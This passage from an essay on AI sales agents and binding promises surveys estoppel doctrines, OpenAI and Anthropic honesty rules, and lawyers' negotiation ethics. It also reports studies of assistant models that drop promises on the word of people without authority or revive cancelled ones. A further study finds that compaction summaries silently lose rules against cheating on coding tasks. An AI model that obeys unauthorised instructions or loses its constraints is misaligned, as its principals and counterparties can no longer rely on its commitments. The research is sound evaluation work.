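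Courts also hold a party to what someone else said on its behalf. In *Grajeda v. Vail Resorts Inc* (2025), Richard Grajeda was suing a ski resort company, and the jury had reached a verdict but not yet announced it. His lawyer told the judge that Grajeda wanted to accept a settlement offer, then reported that the company had withdrawn it before he could accept. The jury then announced a verdict for the company, and Grajeda said he had accepted the offer in time. The Second Circuit refused to let him contradict his lawyer. Otherwise a plaintiff could hear the verdict before choosing between it and the settlement.

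The New York Appellate Division decided a similar case in *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. v Qin Med., P.C.* (2026). A man had signed a disclosure in federal court on behalf of a medical company, acknowledging its debts to a bank, and the company could not later deny owing the money. If the supplier lets an AI advocate file arguments in its name, it will have trouble disowning them in a later case.

### Four related rules

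Four other rules also restrict contradiction. They protect different people, and only one of them always requires reliance.

| Rule | What it stops | Whom it protects | Is reliance required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial estoppel | Winning with one position, then arguing the contrary in another proceeding | Courts and tribunals | Not in most US courts |
| Mend the hold | Changing the reason for not performing a contract once a lawsuit has begun | The other party to the contract | No, though some courts require harm to that party |
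| Prosecution disclaimer | Claiming ground that a patent owner gave up before the patent office | Competitors and the public | No |
| Approbation and reprobation | Taking the benefit of a choice, then rejecting what goes with it | The opponent, and the fairness of the proceedings | No, though the party has usually gained something |
| UNIDROIT Article 1.8 | Acting against an understanding that one gave the other party to a contract | The party that relied on it | Yes, and the reliance must be reasonable |

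"Mend the hold" is a nineteenth-century wrestling term for getting a better grip on an opponent. In *Railway Co. v. McCarthy* (1877), a railroad was sued for failing to make a shipment and said it had lacked the cars. After the evidence closed, it suggested that a law against Sunday work had prevented the shipment. The Supreme Court refused to consider the new excuse.

Posner (1990), in *Harbor Insurance Company v. Continental Bank Corporation*, applied the idea to two insurers. After Continental Bank collapsed, investors accused its directors of fraud. The insurers first argued that they owed nothing because the directors had behaved so badly that the law forbade the bank to cover their liability. A judge was unreceptive, and the bank settled with the investors for $17.5 million. The insurers then argued that they owed nothing because the directors had done nothing wrong, so the bank had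 settled too soon. Posner, writing for the court, ordered a new trial in which the jury would be told that the insurers could not change their defence unless new information or some other change in circumstances justified it.

The insurers had not won with their first argument, so judicial estoppel would not normally have applied. Mend the hold rests on the duty of good faith between parties to a contract, and it can apply within a single lawsuit. Its scope varies, however. Illinois's highest court originally held a party to whatever reason it gave for refusing to perform. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Mending the Hold* explains that a lower appeals court later limited the rule to reasons given once litigation starts, and to switches that harm the opponent. A few states apply it only to changes made in bad faith, according to JD Supra's *Mend the Hold*. So if the supplier's agent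 emails A one excuse for a late delivery and the supplier pleads another in court, this rule may not help A.

Prosecution disclaimer is a rule of patent law, where "prosecution" means the exchange between an applicant and the patent office. Say the supplier applies to patent a bracket, and the examiner objects that an older bracket looks much the same. The supplier answers that its bracket differs because it has a plastic clip, and gets the patent. The supplier cannot later sue a rival whose bracket has a metal clip. In *Omega Engineering v. Raytek* (2003), the US appeals court for patent cases required the disclaimer to be clear and unmistakable. In *Aylus Networks v. Apple* (2017), the same court extended the rule to statements a patent owner makes when defending an existing patent before the patent office.

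The statement counts even if it did not persuade the examiner, because rivals read the public file to find out what they may build. For the same reason, the rule is strict about mistakes. In *Springs Window Fashions v. Novo Industries* (2003), a patent owner said it had misdescribed an earlier invention. The court held it to that description anyway, because it could have corrected the file before the patent issued.

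To approbate and reprobate is to approve and reject the same thing. English courts borrowed the phrase from Scotland. In *Express Newspapers v News (UK) plc* (1990), the *Daily Express* sued the publisher of *Today* for copying quotations from one of its interviews, and the publisher counterclaimed that the *Express* had done the same to *Today*. The *Express* wanted immediate judgment on its own claim while contesting the counterclaim. The court gave judgment on both because the *Express* could not rely on a legal argument as claimant and reject it as defendant.

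English judges have also developed a closer equivalent of judicial estoppel. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys describes a 2021 case in which the Court of Appeal adopted the factors from *New Hampshire v. Maine*. In *Malik v Malik* (2024), the Court of Appeal ruled against a man who claimed to own property through long occupation after telling a judge in 2012 that he was making no such claim. According to Maitland Chambers' *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of estoppel by litigation conduct*, the earlier statement need not be unequivocal. But it must have helped to produce the earlier decision. If it did not, as Estates Gazette explains, changing position only damages the party's credibility.

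New legal advice is not a sufficient excuse either. The Court of Appeal's *Lay and another v Independent Vetcare Limited* (2026) appears to be the decision described in Gatehouse Chambers' *Success in the Court of Appeal for Paul Strelitz and Rob Hammond*. The decision requires the new advice to rest on a material change, such as information the party could not reasonably have obtained before. A supplier would struggle to meet this test by saying that its new model had produced a better argument.

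Article 1.8 is one of the model contract rules from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome. Parties can choose these rules for their contract, and arbitrators sometimes use them. If one party leads the other to an understanding about their dealings, and the other reasonably relies on it to its detriment, the article bars the first party from contradicting it. In the official commentary's example, a landowner is negotiating to put up a new building for a tenant, who lets him think the negotiations are finished. The landowner demolishes the old building and hires contractors while the tenant watches and says nothing. The tenant cannot then say that some terms are still open.

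The tenant has to stand by the understanding because the building is already gone, but the commentary does not always require this. The party who relied must not end up worse off, and reasonable notice or payment of the wasted costs may be enough to prevent that. For example, a buyer that has said it will tolerate late deliveries cannot afterwards claim penalties for them, but it can insist on punctuality in future if it gives fair warning. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, a database of decisions on the UNIDROIT rules, lists only 31 decisions under this article.

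### Where a party may contradict itself

At the start of a lawsuit, neither side knows what the evidence will show. US federal rules therefore let a party put forward as many claims or defences as it has "regardless of consistency", which lawyers call alternative pleading. If A sues over Monday's price, the supplier can answer that its agent never promised to hold the price and that A did not rely on any such promise. It could even deny that the contract exists and argue that A broke it. This does not mislead anyone, because the supplier presents the alternatives together and the court will accept at most one of them. The supplier must still have a reasonable basis for each. Posner criticised the insurers for copying their accusations against the directors from the investors' lawsuits without checking them.

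Courts disagree more about inconsistent positions in separate cases against different opponents. In *BWG v BWF*, Singapore's Court of Appeal allowed inconsistent positions in related proceedings. Quek Anderson (2021) argues in *Blowing hot and cold in litigation* that the court did not adequately explain why the usual doctrines did not apply.

Rule 408 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence protects what each side says in settlement talks. Neither side can use the other's offers or statements to prove or disprove a disputed claim, or to show that a witness has contradicted themselves. Suppose A threatens to sue and the supplier's agent replies, "We did quote you the lower price, so let's split the difference." A cannot use that admission to prove its claim. Without this protection, each side would be afraid to concede anything.

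The protection begins only once a claim is disputed, so it does not cover Monday's sales conversation. A can also prove the quote from Monday's transcript even if the agent repeated it in the settlement talks. If the two sides settle, the rule does not stop either from enforcing the settlement. New Hampshire's position also came out of a compromise, but the state had presented the result to the Supreme Court and obtained a judgment on it.

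The hardest case is an argument of pure law, which is a claim about what a rule means for everyone, such as whether a statute is constitutional. Davis (2003), in *Judicial Estoppel and Inconsistent Positions of Law Applied to Fact*, found that US appeals courts disagreed about whether judicial estoppel covers such arguments. Some courts limited the doctrine to facts, and few gave reasons.

The best case for including them may be *Ragan v. Vosburgh* (1997), which involved a cynical change of position. Two Republicans had supported a lawsuit claiming that North Carolina's statewide elections for judges were unconstitutional. The court ordered elections by district, and the two men ran for judgeships and lost. They would have won under the old system, so they went back to court and argued that it had been constitutional. The appeals court did not allow the argument.

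Davis thinks that courts should still allow such switches. If they didn't, a third candidate in the same position who had not joined the first lawsuit could challenge the new system and perhaps win, while the other two would have to live with a law that the court had found unconstitutional. Parties also can't easily predict when a general legal argument will hurt them later. A firm might argue in a small case that having a website exposes a company to lawsuits in other states, and then face a much larger lawsuit because of its own website. Courts also develop the law by hearing both sides of a question more than once, and the rules of precedent already discourage them from contradicting themselves.

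Davis would apply estoppel when a party argues about how the law applies to particular facts, since the facts limit how far the bar can reach. This line seems right, and *DotConnectAfrica* is consistent with it. The court refused to exempt legal assertions, but the assertion before it concerned a single waiver signed by one applicant. An insurer whose AI advocate handles thousands of claims could therefore argue for different readings of a statute in different cases, but it should not be able to tell one tribunal that a policy covers a particular flood and another that the same policy doesn't.

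### The part that was both custom-made and standard

Suppose A orders 500 brackets from the supplier for $40,000 and then cancels. In arbitration, the supplier's AI advocate argues that the brackets are custom-made and that nobody else would buy them. Under US sales law, a seller can usually recover the full price of finished goods only if it cannot reasonably resell them. The arbitrator agrees that the brackets have no other buyer and awards the supplier $40,000.

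A year later, A orders the same bracket under a new contract with no arbitration clause. The supplier delivers late, A's production line stops, and A sues for $60,000. The supplier's advocate now argues that the bracket is a standard part, so A could have avoided the loss by buying replacements from a distributor the next day.

**Clear inconsistency.** The advocate could say that "custom-made" and "standard" meant different things in the two cases. This sometimes works. Davis describes a woman named Cleveland who received disability benefits after a stroke by saying that she could not work, then sued her former employer, arguing that she could have done her job with reasonable adjustments. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that both claims could be true, because the benefits system does not consider such adjustments. The supplier's claims are harder to reconcile this way, since a distributor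 that stocks the bracket must have customers for it. But if other manufacturers adopted the design during the year, both statements may have been true when the advocate made them.

**Success.** A can show that the supplier's argument succeeded, because the arbitrator awarded the full price on the ground that the brackets had no other buyer. This would be harder to show if the award stated only an amount, without reasons, as commercial arbitration awards in the United States often do. If the arbitrator had rejected the argument and awarded only a small sum for lost profit, most courts would let the supplier change its position.

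**Unfair advantage.** The supplier collected $40,000 on the ground that the brackets had no market. If it can now avoid paying $60,000 on the ground that they have one, A will lose both times.

The supplier might claim an honest mistake, saying that its advocate in the first case misread a drawing and called a catalogue part custom-made. A court would probably ask why nobody checked, since the supplier made the brackets and knew who bought them, and might also ask whether the supplier had offered to return the money. The supplier might instead say that its advocate in the second case had no record of the first case. This excuse is weaker because the exception for mistakes concerns why a party took its earlier position, not whether it later forgot that position.

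Given these factors, the court would probably stop the supplier from calling the bracket standard. A would still have to prove that the delay caused its loss. In a court that applies judicial estoppel only to facts, the supplier might argue that "custom-made" is a legal conclusion, but whether anyone else bought the bracket is a factual question.

If buyer B had brought the second case, most US courts could still apply the rule. Davis found that most don't require reliance or the same opponent in both cases, because the rule is meant to protect the courts. But B might never learn what the supplier had argued in a private arbitration.

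### The same test in a private negotiation

Most of what the supplier's agent says will never come before a tribunal, and courts are unlikely to extend judicial estoppel to cover it. Davis describes *Stella v. Graham-Paige Motors* (1958), in which an appeals court refused to apply the rule to an estimate of a share's value made in the ordinary course of business. That makes sense, because inconsistent sales pitches do not produce inconsistent court rulings. But businesses could write a similar rule into their contracts, and a marketplace could require it of every agent that trades there.

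Clear inconsistency would still be necessary. An agent doesn't contradict itself by lowering its asking price, but it does by saying "full until March" and "available in January", unless something changed in between. The unfair advantage factor also applies. If the supplier raises its price after A has turned other suppliers away, it profits from A's trust just as New Hampshire tried to profit from the earlier judgment.

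The success requirement needs a substitute, because no judge has accepted the agent's earlier statement. The natural substitute is reasonable reliance by the counterparty, which Article 1.8 already uses. A would have to show that it did something costly, such as booking another factory or signing at a higher price, and that the agent's statement was a reason for doing it.

This substitute also deals with most bluffs. Under the UNIDROIT commentary, whether reliance counts depends on the setting of the parties' dealings and what they could reasonably expect of each other. On that test, "We cannot go any lower" would rarely bind the supplier, but a statement about the factory's calendar usually would. Statements such as "Another buyer wants this slot" fall in between, and the agent's answer to a direct question could help decide these cases. Suppose A explains that it is about to cancel another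 order and asks whether the other buyer is real. The agent can decline to answer, but if it says yes, A has a good reason to rely on that answer.

The remedy should be milder than in court. A judge who applies judicial estoppel usually forbids the new position. In a negotiation, the supplier might correct its statement about January before A acts on it, or pay A's cancellation fee if the correction comes too late. A promise to hold a price is different, because the supplier has agreed not to change it. If a rule treated every passing remark as binding, agents would attach a disclaimer to everything they said, and buyers would learn less.

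A rule based on reliance misses some contradictions. If A did nothing after hearing that January was full, the contrary answer to B harmed neither buyer, so nobody could complain under the rule. Judicial estoppel avoids this problem because the court has its own interest in consistent answers. A marketplace operator could act on a similar interest by requiring agents to give every buyer the same facts about stock and delivery dates, and by penalising contradictions even when no buyer has lost money. It should not require uniform prices, since a seller is normally free to offer different buyers different deals.

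The rule should bind the principal, whatever form it takes. In the bracket example, the supplier received the $40,000, so it should not be able to contradict the argument that earned the money. Suppose another firm uses the same model to argue that its similar bracket is standard. That firm gained nothing from the arbitration and probably never heard of it. A bar on the model would bind that firm too, as if one lawyer's argument for a client bound all the lawyer's other clients. Davis's worry about unforeseeable consequences would then be far more serious, because no firm could find out what the model had said for all the others. A firm could also avoid the bar by switching to another model.

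A bar on the individual agent or session would have the opposite fault, since the supplier could escape it by starting a new one. The supplier might also try to escape by giving the second agent to a subsidiary. UNIDROIT's commentary on good faith describes a company that sets up an affiliate to take over part of its production in order to avoid its obligations to a customer. The company cannot use the affiliate to escape those obligations, and a supplier that creates a subsidiary just to contradict itself should likewise be held to its earlier position.

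## How an agent may change its position or be released from a promise

On Friday the supplier's sales director tells the agent to ignore Monday's price and quote buyer A a higher one. The agent works for the supplier, so it would normally do what the director asks. But the promise to hold the price for 30 days was made to A, so the director has no power to cancel it, however senior they are at the supplier.

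### Who can cancel a promise

An agent is released from a commitment when someone entitled to cancel it does so. This entitlement is called standing. Philosophers of promising and researchers on software agents both say that the creditor has standing. Wei and colleagues extend it to anyone the creditor has put in charge of that promise, and to anyone the agent's operator has authorised by policy to cancel it. Standing depends on the promise as well as the person. A junior buyer whom A has put in charge of this order can cancel the price hold, though A's chief engineer perhaps cannot.

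A policy of this kind suits a single company, which may decide that managers can cancel their staff's room bookings. Between firms, such a policy should count against A only if A accepted it, for example by agreeing on Monday that the price hold would lapse if steel rose by 10%. Otherwise the supplier could write a policy letting its own director release it from promises to customers, and every price hold would last only as long as the supplier liked.

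How the agent should respond also depends on the kind of message. A direct cancellation or a hint counts only if the speaker has standing. A second-hand report, such as a colleague's remark that Alice no longer needs the room, is only evidence of what Alice did, so the agent should ask Alice. Anyone may point out that a promise has become impossible to keep, but the agent should check before dropping it. If Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the agent to go ahead, the promise stays cancelled, because someone who could not release the agent from it cannot revive it either.

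### Six models in a simulated office

Wei and colleagues measured the forgetting rates in the control runs of a larger experiment on these rules. In a typical episode, Alice asks the team's shared assistant to book a room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Someone then cancels. Either one or twenty steps later, the chat receives an automated notice that the agenda is final, and the assistant has to decide whether to book the room.

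The researchers wrote fifteen situations, which differ in who cancels and how. They combined these with eight tasks, three wordings, two delays, and the presence or absence of a written policy on cancellations, which makes 1,440 episodes. Six models ran all of them. The published rates exclude the two tasks that the researchers had used to tune their prompts, which leaves 1,080 episodes.

An assistant can wrongly drop a promise because someone without the authority to release it said it could, or wrongly carry out a promise that the creditor, or a delegate the creditor named, has already released. Both errors need to be measured, because an assistant that always books the room never makes the first and one that never books it never makes the second. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage without the written policy, then the percentage with it.

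| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise on the word of someone without standing | Fully correct | Fully correct with policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 32 → 44 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 35 → 63 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 36 → 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 25 → 35 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 29 → 49 | 83 |
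| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 50 → 81 | not tested |

The third column also counts promises that the agent forgot. Llama-3.1-8B dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled anything, so its 61% does not show that it was obeying the wrong people.

When Alice herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B would reply that it understood and would not book the room, then book it when the notice arrived. It carried out the promise in 69% of the runs in which the creditor had directly cancelled. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but when a colleague of equal rank told it to drop the promise, it obeyed in 89% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Wei and colleagues conclude that being larger makes models better at keeping track of a conversation but does not teach them who may release a promise. The comparison between the two Qwen models is not perfectly controlled, since they also ran on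 different servers and at different numerical precision.

The sender's rank had its clearest effect when a message left room for doubt. Without the policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a hint from the creditor's manager, and in 22% after the same hint from a peer. The model asked the creditor in 89% of runs when a peer reported that the creditor had cancelled, but never when the manager reported it.

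Without the policy, five of the models also revived cancelled promises on a bystander's say-so in 67% to 100% of runs, often before the agenda was final. Only gpt-6.1-sol did so rarely, in 8% of runs. This could be the most expensive error for a supplier. If A cancels an order for 500 brackets and one of A's engineers then writes that it should go ahead, the supplier's agent might start making parts that nobody with authority at A wants.

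### What the written policy and the ledger repaired

The one-paragraph policy allowed only the person who made a request, or a delegate they had named, to cancel it. A manager had no automatic right to do so. If anyone else cancelled a request or reported a cancellation, the assistant had to check with the requester. If a delegate cancelled, the assistant had to tell the requester.

The policy worked well on the models that had been too obedient. Unauthorised releases almost disappeared for gpt-6.1-sol, and for Qwen3.8-27B they fell to roughly that model's rate of ordinary forgetting. But the policy did not stop the smaller models from carrying out promises they had been released from, and gpt-6-luna did so more than twice as often with the policy as without it.

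To find out why, Wei and colleagues removed the policy and gave the models other information instead. Adding a note after every message, stating whom the promise belonged to, reduced unauthorised releases. But three of the four models most prone to the opposite error, carrying out a promise after its release, made that error more often. Gemma-4-12B went from carrying out 53% of released promises to 74%, because the note still listed the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. When the researchers added a line recording the release, Gemma-4-12B's rate fell to 32% and gpt-6-luna's fell from 37% to 3%.

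No outside observer will supply such a line in a real deployment, so the researchers gave five of the models a commitment ledger that listed each open promise with its creditor and status. The agent updated the ledger itself and saw it again after every message. They left out gpt-6.1-sol, which had never carried out released promises. With the ledger, even without the policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out released promises in only 6% of runs and Gemma-4-12B in 4%.

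But the ledger had a bad side effect. Without a rule on who could release a promise, the models recorded cancellations as valid even when they came from people with no authority to cancel, in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on those records. After subtracting cases of forgetting, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of unauthorised release rose from 9% to 67%. A supplier that installs a ledger without a release policy could therefore make its agent less reliable.

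The two together did best. With both, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four models gained 4 to 10 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

Some failures persisted even with the policy. When a colleague truthfully said that the promised action had become impossible, the correct response was to check the claim, drop the promise and tell the creditor why, so that the creditor would not keep waiting. No model did all three in more than 22% of runs.

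The office was artificial, the messages were scripted in English, and only the creditor answered the assistant's questions. Nobody stood to make money if the assistant dropped its promise. The people without standing to release it were colleagues of the creditor, whereas on Friday the pressure comes from the agent's own principal. Agents probably give way to their principals even more readily, but this experiment cannot confirm that.

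### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by those of the developer who builds a product on the model and then those of the user who talks to it. A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level, and the model's own past messages have no authority. If A types into the supplier's chat window, A is a user and ranks below the supplier. If the supplier then changes its instructions on Friday, under this ranking the new price takes precedence and Monday's promise carries no weight.

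OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company ranks instructions by their source. If models instead chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That is a fair argument for letting the supplier decide whether to go back on its word. But the ranking only determines what the agent does next, not whether A still has a claim. The agent can follow the director's instruction while the supplier still has an obligation to A.

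The rule against lying is more useful to A, because it covers third parties as well as users and developers. It forbids the agent from making false statements or deliberately withholding important information. Only an explicit instruction from a developer or user can override it, so telling the agent to maximise revenue would not permit it to deny that Monday's promise exists.

OpenAI's rules are less clear about an explicit order to deny the promise. In OpenAI's example, which is mild, a developer does not want users to know which model its chatbot runs on, and the chatbot says it isn't sure. Lying to a buyer about a price hold could be fraud, and a separate rule that developers cannot override requires the model to operate within the law. OpenAI also warns developers that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

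This version of the document, from October 2025, has no section on keeping promises. OpenAI revised it in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new section in the August revision on being clear about capabilities and limits, which should discourage empty promises, but they list nothing about promises to outsiders.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes keeping commitments among the basic norms that Claude should respect by default. Its standards for a conscientious professional include doing what you say you will do and not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. Honesty is nearly an absolute rule in the constitution, and a business that deploys Claude cannot instruct it to be dishonest with users.

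So an agent built on Claude should refuse to tell A that there was never a price hold. It is less clear whether the agent should also refuse to quote the higher price, because under the constitution Claude should also follow a business's reasonable instructions. The constitution has no rule on who may release an agent from a promise, so a supplier that wants one has to write it.

### What lawyers may say for a client

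Lawyers have long had to speak for one side while dealing fairly with the other. Most US states base their professional rules on the American Bar Association's model rules. Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The official comment adds that, by convention, people do not ordinarily treat certain statements in a negotiation as statements of material fact, such as estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept.

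The ABA's ethics committee explained the difference in Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006). A lawyer may understate how far a client is willing to compromise. But a lawyer for an employer may not tell a union that a new benefit would cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it would cost $20. By this standard, the supplier's agent could falsely say "We cannot go any lower," but it could not falsely claim that the production calendar was full.

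The developers' rules seem stricter than this, since both companies tell their models not to tell even white lies. An agent that took them literally would say "Our offer is $80 a unit" without claiming that the supplier could go no lower. The *Model Spec* may leave some room for bluffing, because OpenAI does not count a statement as a lie if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Its example is invented statistics for a satirical article. A claim about a lowest price might qualify too, although a buyer new to negotiation could believe it.

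Lawyers also argue opposite positions for different clients. The ABA's comment on Model Rule 1.7 ordinarily allows this in different courts, even if a win for one client might set an unhelpful precedent for another. It becomes a conflict of interest when there is a significant risk that the work for one client will materially limit what the lawyer can do for the other. In *Williams v. State* (2002), a Delaware lawyer was appealing two death sentences. He had argued for one client that the judge gave the jury's recommendation too little weight, and he needed to argue for the other that the judge gave it too much. Delaware's Supreme Court let him withdraw from the second case because success in either appeal could have led to the other client's execution.

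An AI advocate that serves several clients should face a similar check before it files opposing arguments in the same court. The comparison does not excuse the supplier's sales agent, however. A lawyer's freedom to argue both sides concerns disputed questions of law, and both clients in such cases have their own interests to defend. The sales agent represents only the supplier, which has one calendar. If nothing changed between Monday and Tuesday, the agent told either A or B something false about January.

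### Loyalty and confidential reasons

Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer science has paid too little attention to two parts of agency law: loyalty to the principal and the treatment of third parties. Loyalty means that everything the agent does in the relationship must be for the principal's benefit. If a principal sends a human agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. In their AI example, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 and at $450, and pays the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller.

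By this standard, an agent that keeps Monday's price after the price of steel has risen looks disloyal to the supplier, because it is spending the supplier's money to stay consistent.

But the supplier made the promise, not the agent, and by keeping it the agent fulfills an obligation that its principal took on. The duty of loyalty mainly guards against agents that serve themselves, or the company that provides them, at the principal's expense. It also doesn't extend to deceiving outsiders. As Riedl and Desai write, "The principal's authority never supersedes the law."

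A real conflict arises when the supplier is legally free to withdraw the hold, perhaps because A filed the quote away without acting on it and local rules protect only buyers who did act. The agent should not keep selling at the old price against the supplier's wishes. It should promptly tell A that the supplier has withdrawn the offer, so that A does not start relying on it.

Loyalty and openness can also conflict over the reasons for a change. On Tuesday the agent told B that the January slot was available. Suppose A takes the slot on Wednesday, under a contract that forbids the supplier to disclose A's orders. On Thursday B tries to book it and asks why it is gone. Telling B that A bought the slot would breach that contract, and blaming a broken machine would be a lie.

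The agent can avoid both by saying that January is no longer available and that it does not discuss why its schedule changes. B needs to know about the change to plan, but does not need to know the reason. Similarly, a lawyer who discovers that a client is using the lawyer's work to commit fraud may have to withdraw, and can disown an earlier opinion or document without revealing what the client said in confidence.

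A refusal can still leak information. If the agent explains machine faults freely and goes silent only when another customer is involved, B will soon learn what the silence means. If B knows that only one rival needs that kind of capacity, it can probably guess the name too. OpenAI describes the same problem with confidential instructions. A user who gets different replies to right and wrong guesses can work out the secret one guess at a time, so the model should refuse even when the guess is wrong. The supplier's agent should therefore never give a reason for a schedule change, even a harmless one. That will annoy some buyers, but it protects A without requiring the agent to lie.

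OpenAI's rules go further for information that someone has explicitly marked as confidential. They rank a good answer first and a refusal second, but they rank even an outright lie above revealing the secret. The ranking is meant for cases where users deliberately try to trick the model, which OpenAI expects to be extremely rare in normal use. It would be a bad guide for sales, where an agent can nearly always refuse to answer and a buyer may spend money because of a false answer.

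### Should agents be free to change their minds?

Some people would object to this whole approach because an AI agent that resists its principal for the sake of strangers is hard to control, and strangers will exploit it. OpenAI's rules include an example much like the one-dollar Chevrolet Tahoe. If an agent treated its promises as binding even against its principal, anyone who talked it into a promise would gain some power over the firm.

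Contract law doesn't always require performance. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that the common-law duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. Suppose a supplier promised to sell parts to buyer A at Monday's price, but steel has since risen so much that the supplier would lose $20,000 on the sale. A could buy the same parts elsewhere for $5,000 more. If the supplier breaks its promise and pays A that $5,000, A is no worse off and the supplier saves $15,000. An agent that insisted on performance would waste that money. And if everyone knew that agents could revise anything they said, buyers would stop relying on them and nobody would be misled.

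The steel example is a good argument for changing course, but only if the supplier pays A, and preferably if it also asks A for a release. The supplier could offer A $8,000 to give up the price hold, which would leave A $3,000 ahead and save the supplier $12,000. Because the supplier can only guess at A's costs, asking also protects A if the true loss is $30,000 rather than $5,000. Neither the payment nor the release can happen if the agent quotes the new price in a fresh session as though Monday's conversation hadn't happened.

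Suppliers would also be worse off if buyers ignored whatever agents promise. A buyer will often pay more, or commit earlier, for a price it can count on, and a supplier can't offer such a price if its agent is always free to change it. If the supplier only wants to give a rough figure, its agent can call the figure an estimate.

The worry about control is more serious, and keeping the agent's power to resist very narrow addresses it. The agent should not ship goods at Monday's price against the director's orders, or secretly advise A to sue. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, which seems sensible here. The agent only has to decline to deceive A and pass the decision to a person. The supplier can still break its promise, but it cannot use the agent to hide that. The dealer in the one-dollar car case can limit what its chatbot is able to promise.

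### What the agent should do on Friday

Before the agent quotes A a new price, it can work through four steps.

1. **Find the earlier statement.** The agent looks for anything the supplier has told A about this order. If it finds no record and A mentions a price hold, the agent should ask for a copy of the message. It should not deny that the hold exists, since a session that starts blank has no basis for a denial.

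2. **Classify it.** The price hold is a promise and "full until March" is a statement of fact. If the agent also said on Monday that it could not go any lower, that was a bluff, and it may offer a lower price without further ceremony.

3. **Ask whether A relied on it.** Reliance affects how quickly the agent must act and how much the supplier might owe. It does not decide whether there was a promise. The agent often cannot see what A has done, so if a statement invited reliance, it should ask A or assume that A relied on it.

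4. **Check who may release it.** The sales director cannot. The manager at A who requested the quote can, and so can A's own purchasing agent if A has given it charge of the order. If one of A's engineers writes that the parts are probably no longer needed, the supplier's agent should ask the manager. The jump in steel prices releases nobody.

The agent's next step depends on what the supplier wants. If the director has given no instruction and only the cost of steel has changed, the agent keeps the promise and quotes Monday's price.

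If a January slot has opened since Monday, the agent corrects its earlier statement openly. It can write to A: "On Monday we told you that capacity was full until March. A January slot has since opened." The supplier may be legally required to do this anyway if A is about to sign. The message should mention the earlier statement, because otherwise A might not realise that a plan based on it is out of date. The message should leave out the reason the slot opened.

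If the director orders a higher price, the agent refers the matter upward before it writes to A. The director may not know about the hold. The agent should report what it promised, when the hold expires and roughly what it would cost to honour. It should also set out the choices, which are to keep the price, offer A money for a release, or withdraw the price and face a possible claim. Since the director gave the order, someone with authority over both sales and legal risk should probably decide. If that person chooses to withdraw the price, the agent tells A plainly that the supplier is going back on a price it had promised to hold.

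If a promise will outlast an agent's authority, a person should agree to take it over before the agent makes it. OpenAI wants every agent to work within an agreed scope that includes a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone renews its permission. A supplier's agent with a one-week limit, for example, should not offer a 30-day hold unless a person at the supplier has agreed to take over the promise.

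If the director tells the agent to say that there was never a price hold, or that January is still full when it isn't, the agent should refuse. It should also tell the director it has refused, so nobody at the supplier assumes A has received the message.

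## Agents that do not remember what they promised

On Friday, the supplier's agent can look up what it promised buyer A only if some record of Monday's price hold has reached the new session. The promise can be lost at several points, the first before Monday's conversation ends.

### How a promise gets lost

When a long conversation fills the model's context window, the software has the model summarise the work so far, discards the full text and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two, even though the agents had instructions to keep any constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left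 out 2.7 of the rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops the rules because it can continue without them. They also looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which the summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building by rereading its own files, whereas an instruction to leave something alone often exists only in the conversation. A price hold is more like the second kind of instruction. The agent can finish Monday's sales conversation without it, and the hold won't be in the supplier's files unless someone records it there.

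Even if the agent writes a note to its memory store before the session ends, the note may be too vague to use. *Always-On Agents* warns that condensing old notes can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs. The note "A liked the bracket price and we agreed to hold it" omits the price and when the hold ends, so the agent can't learn either from it in Friday's session.

An agent still has to retrieve a good note at the right time. Many memory systems search for stored text that resembles the current message, so a question from A about brackets might bring up last spring's quote instead of Monday's. The agent must also recognise when to act on the note. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a discussion of revisions reminds an agent that someone wants it to share some slides, but it is too early to share them.

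*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this by giving agents 81 deferred tasks to carry out during a simulated week while they did other work. The best result was 65.1%, on a score that penalises both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time. Agents rarely noticed cues they had to look for, such as a new message. On tasks with such cues, the best of eight set-ups acted on time in only 15.8% of cases. If A orders by email on the 29th day and the agent does not check the inbox until the 31st, the agent may tell A that the hold has expired.

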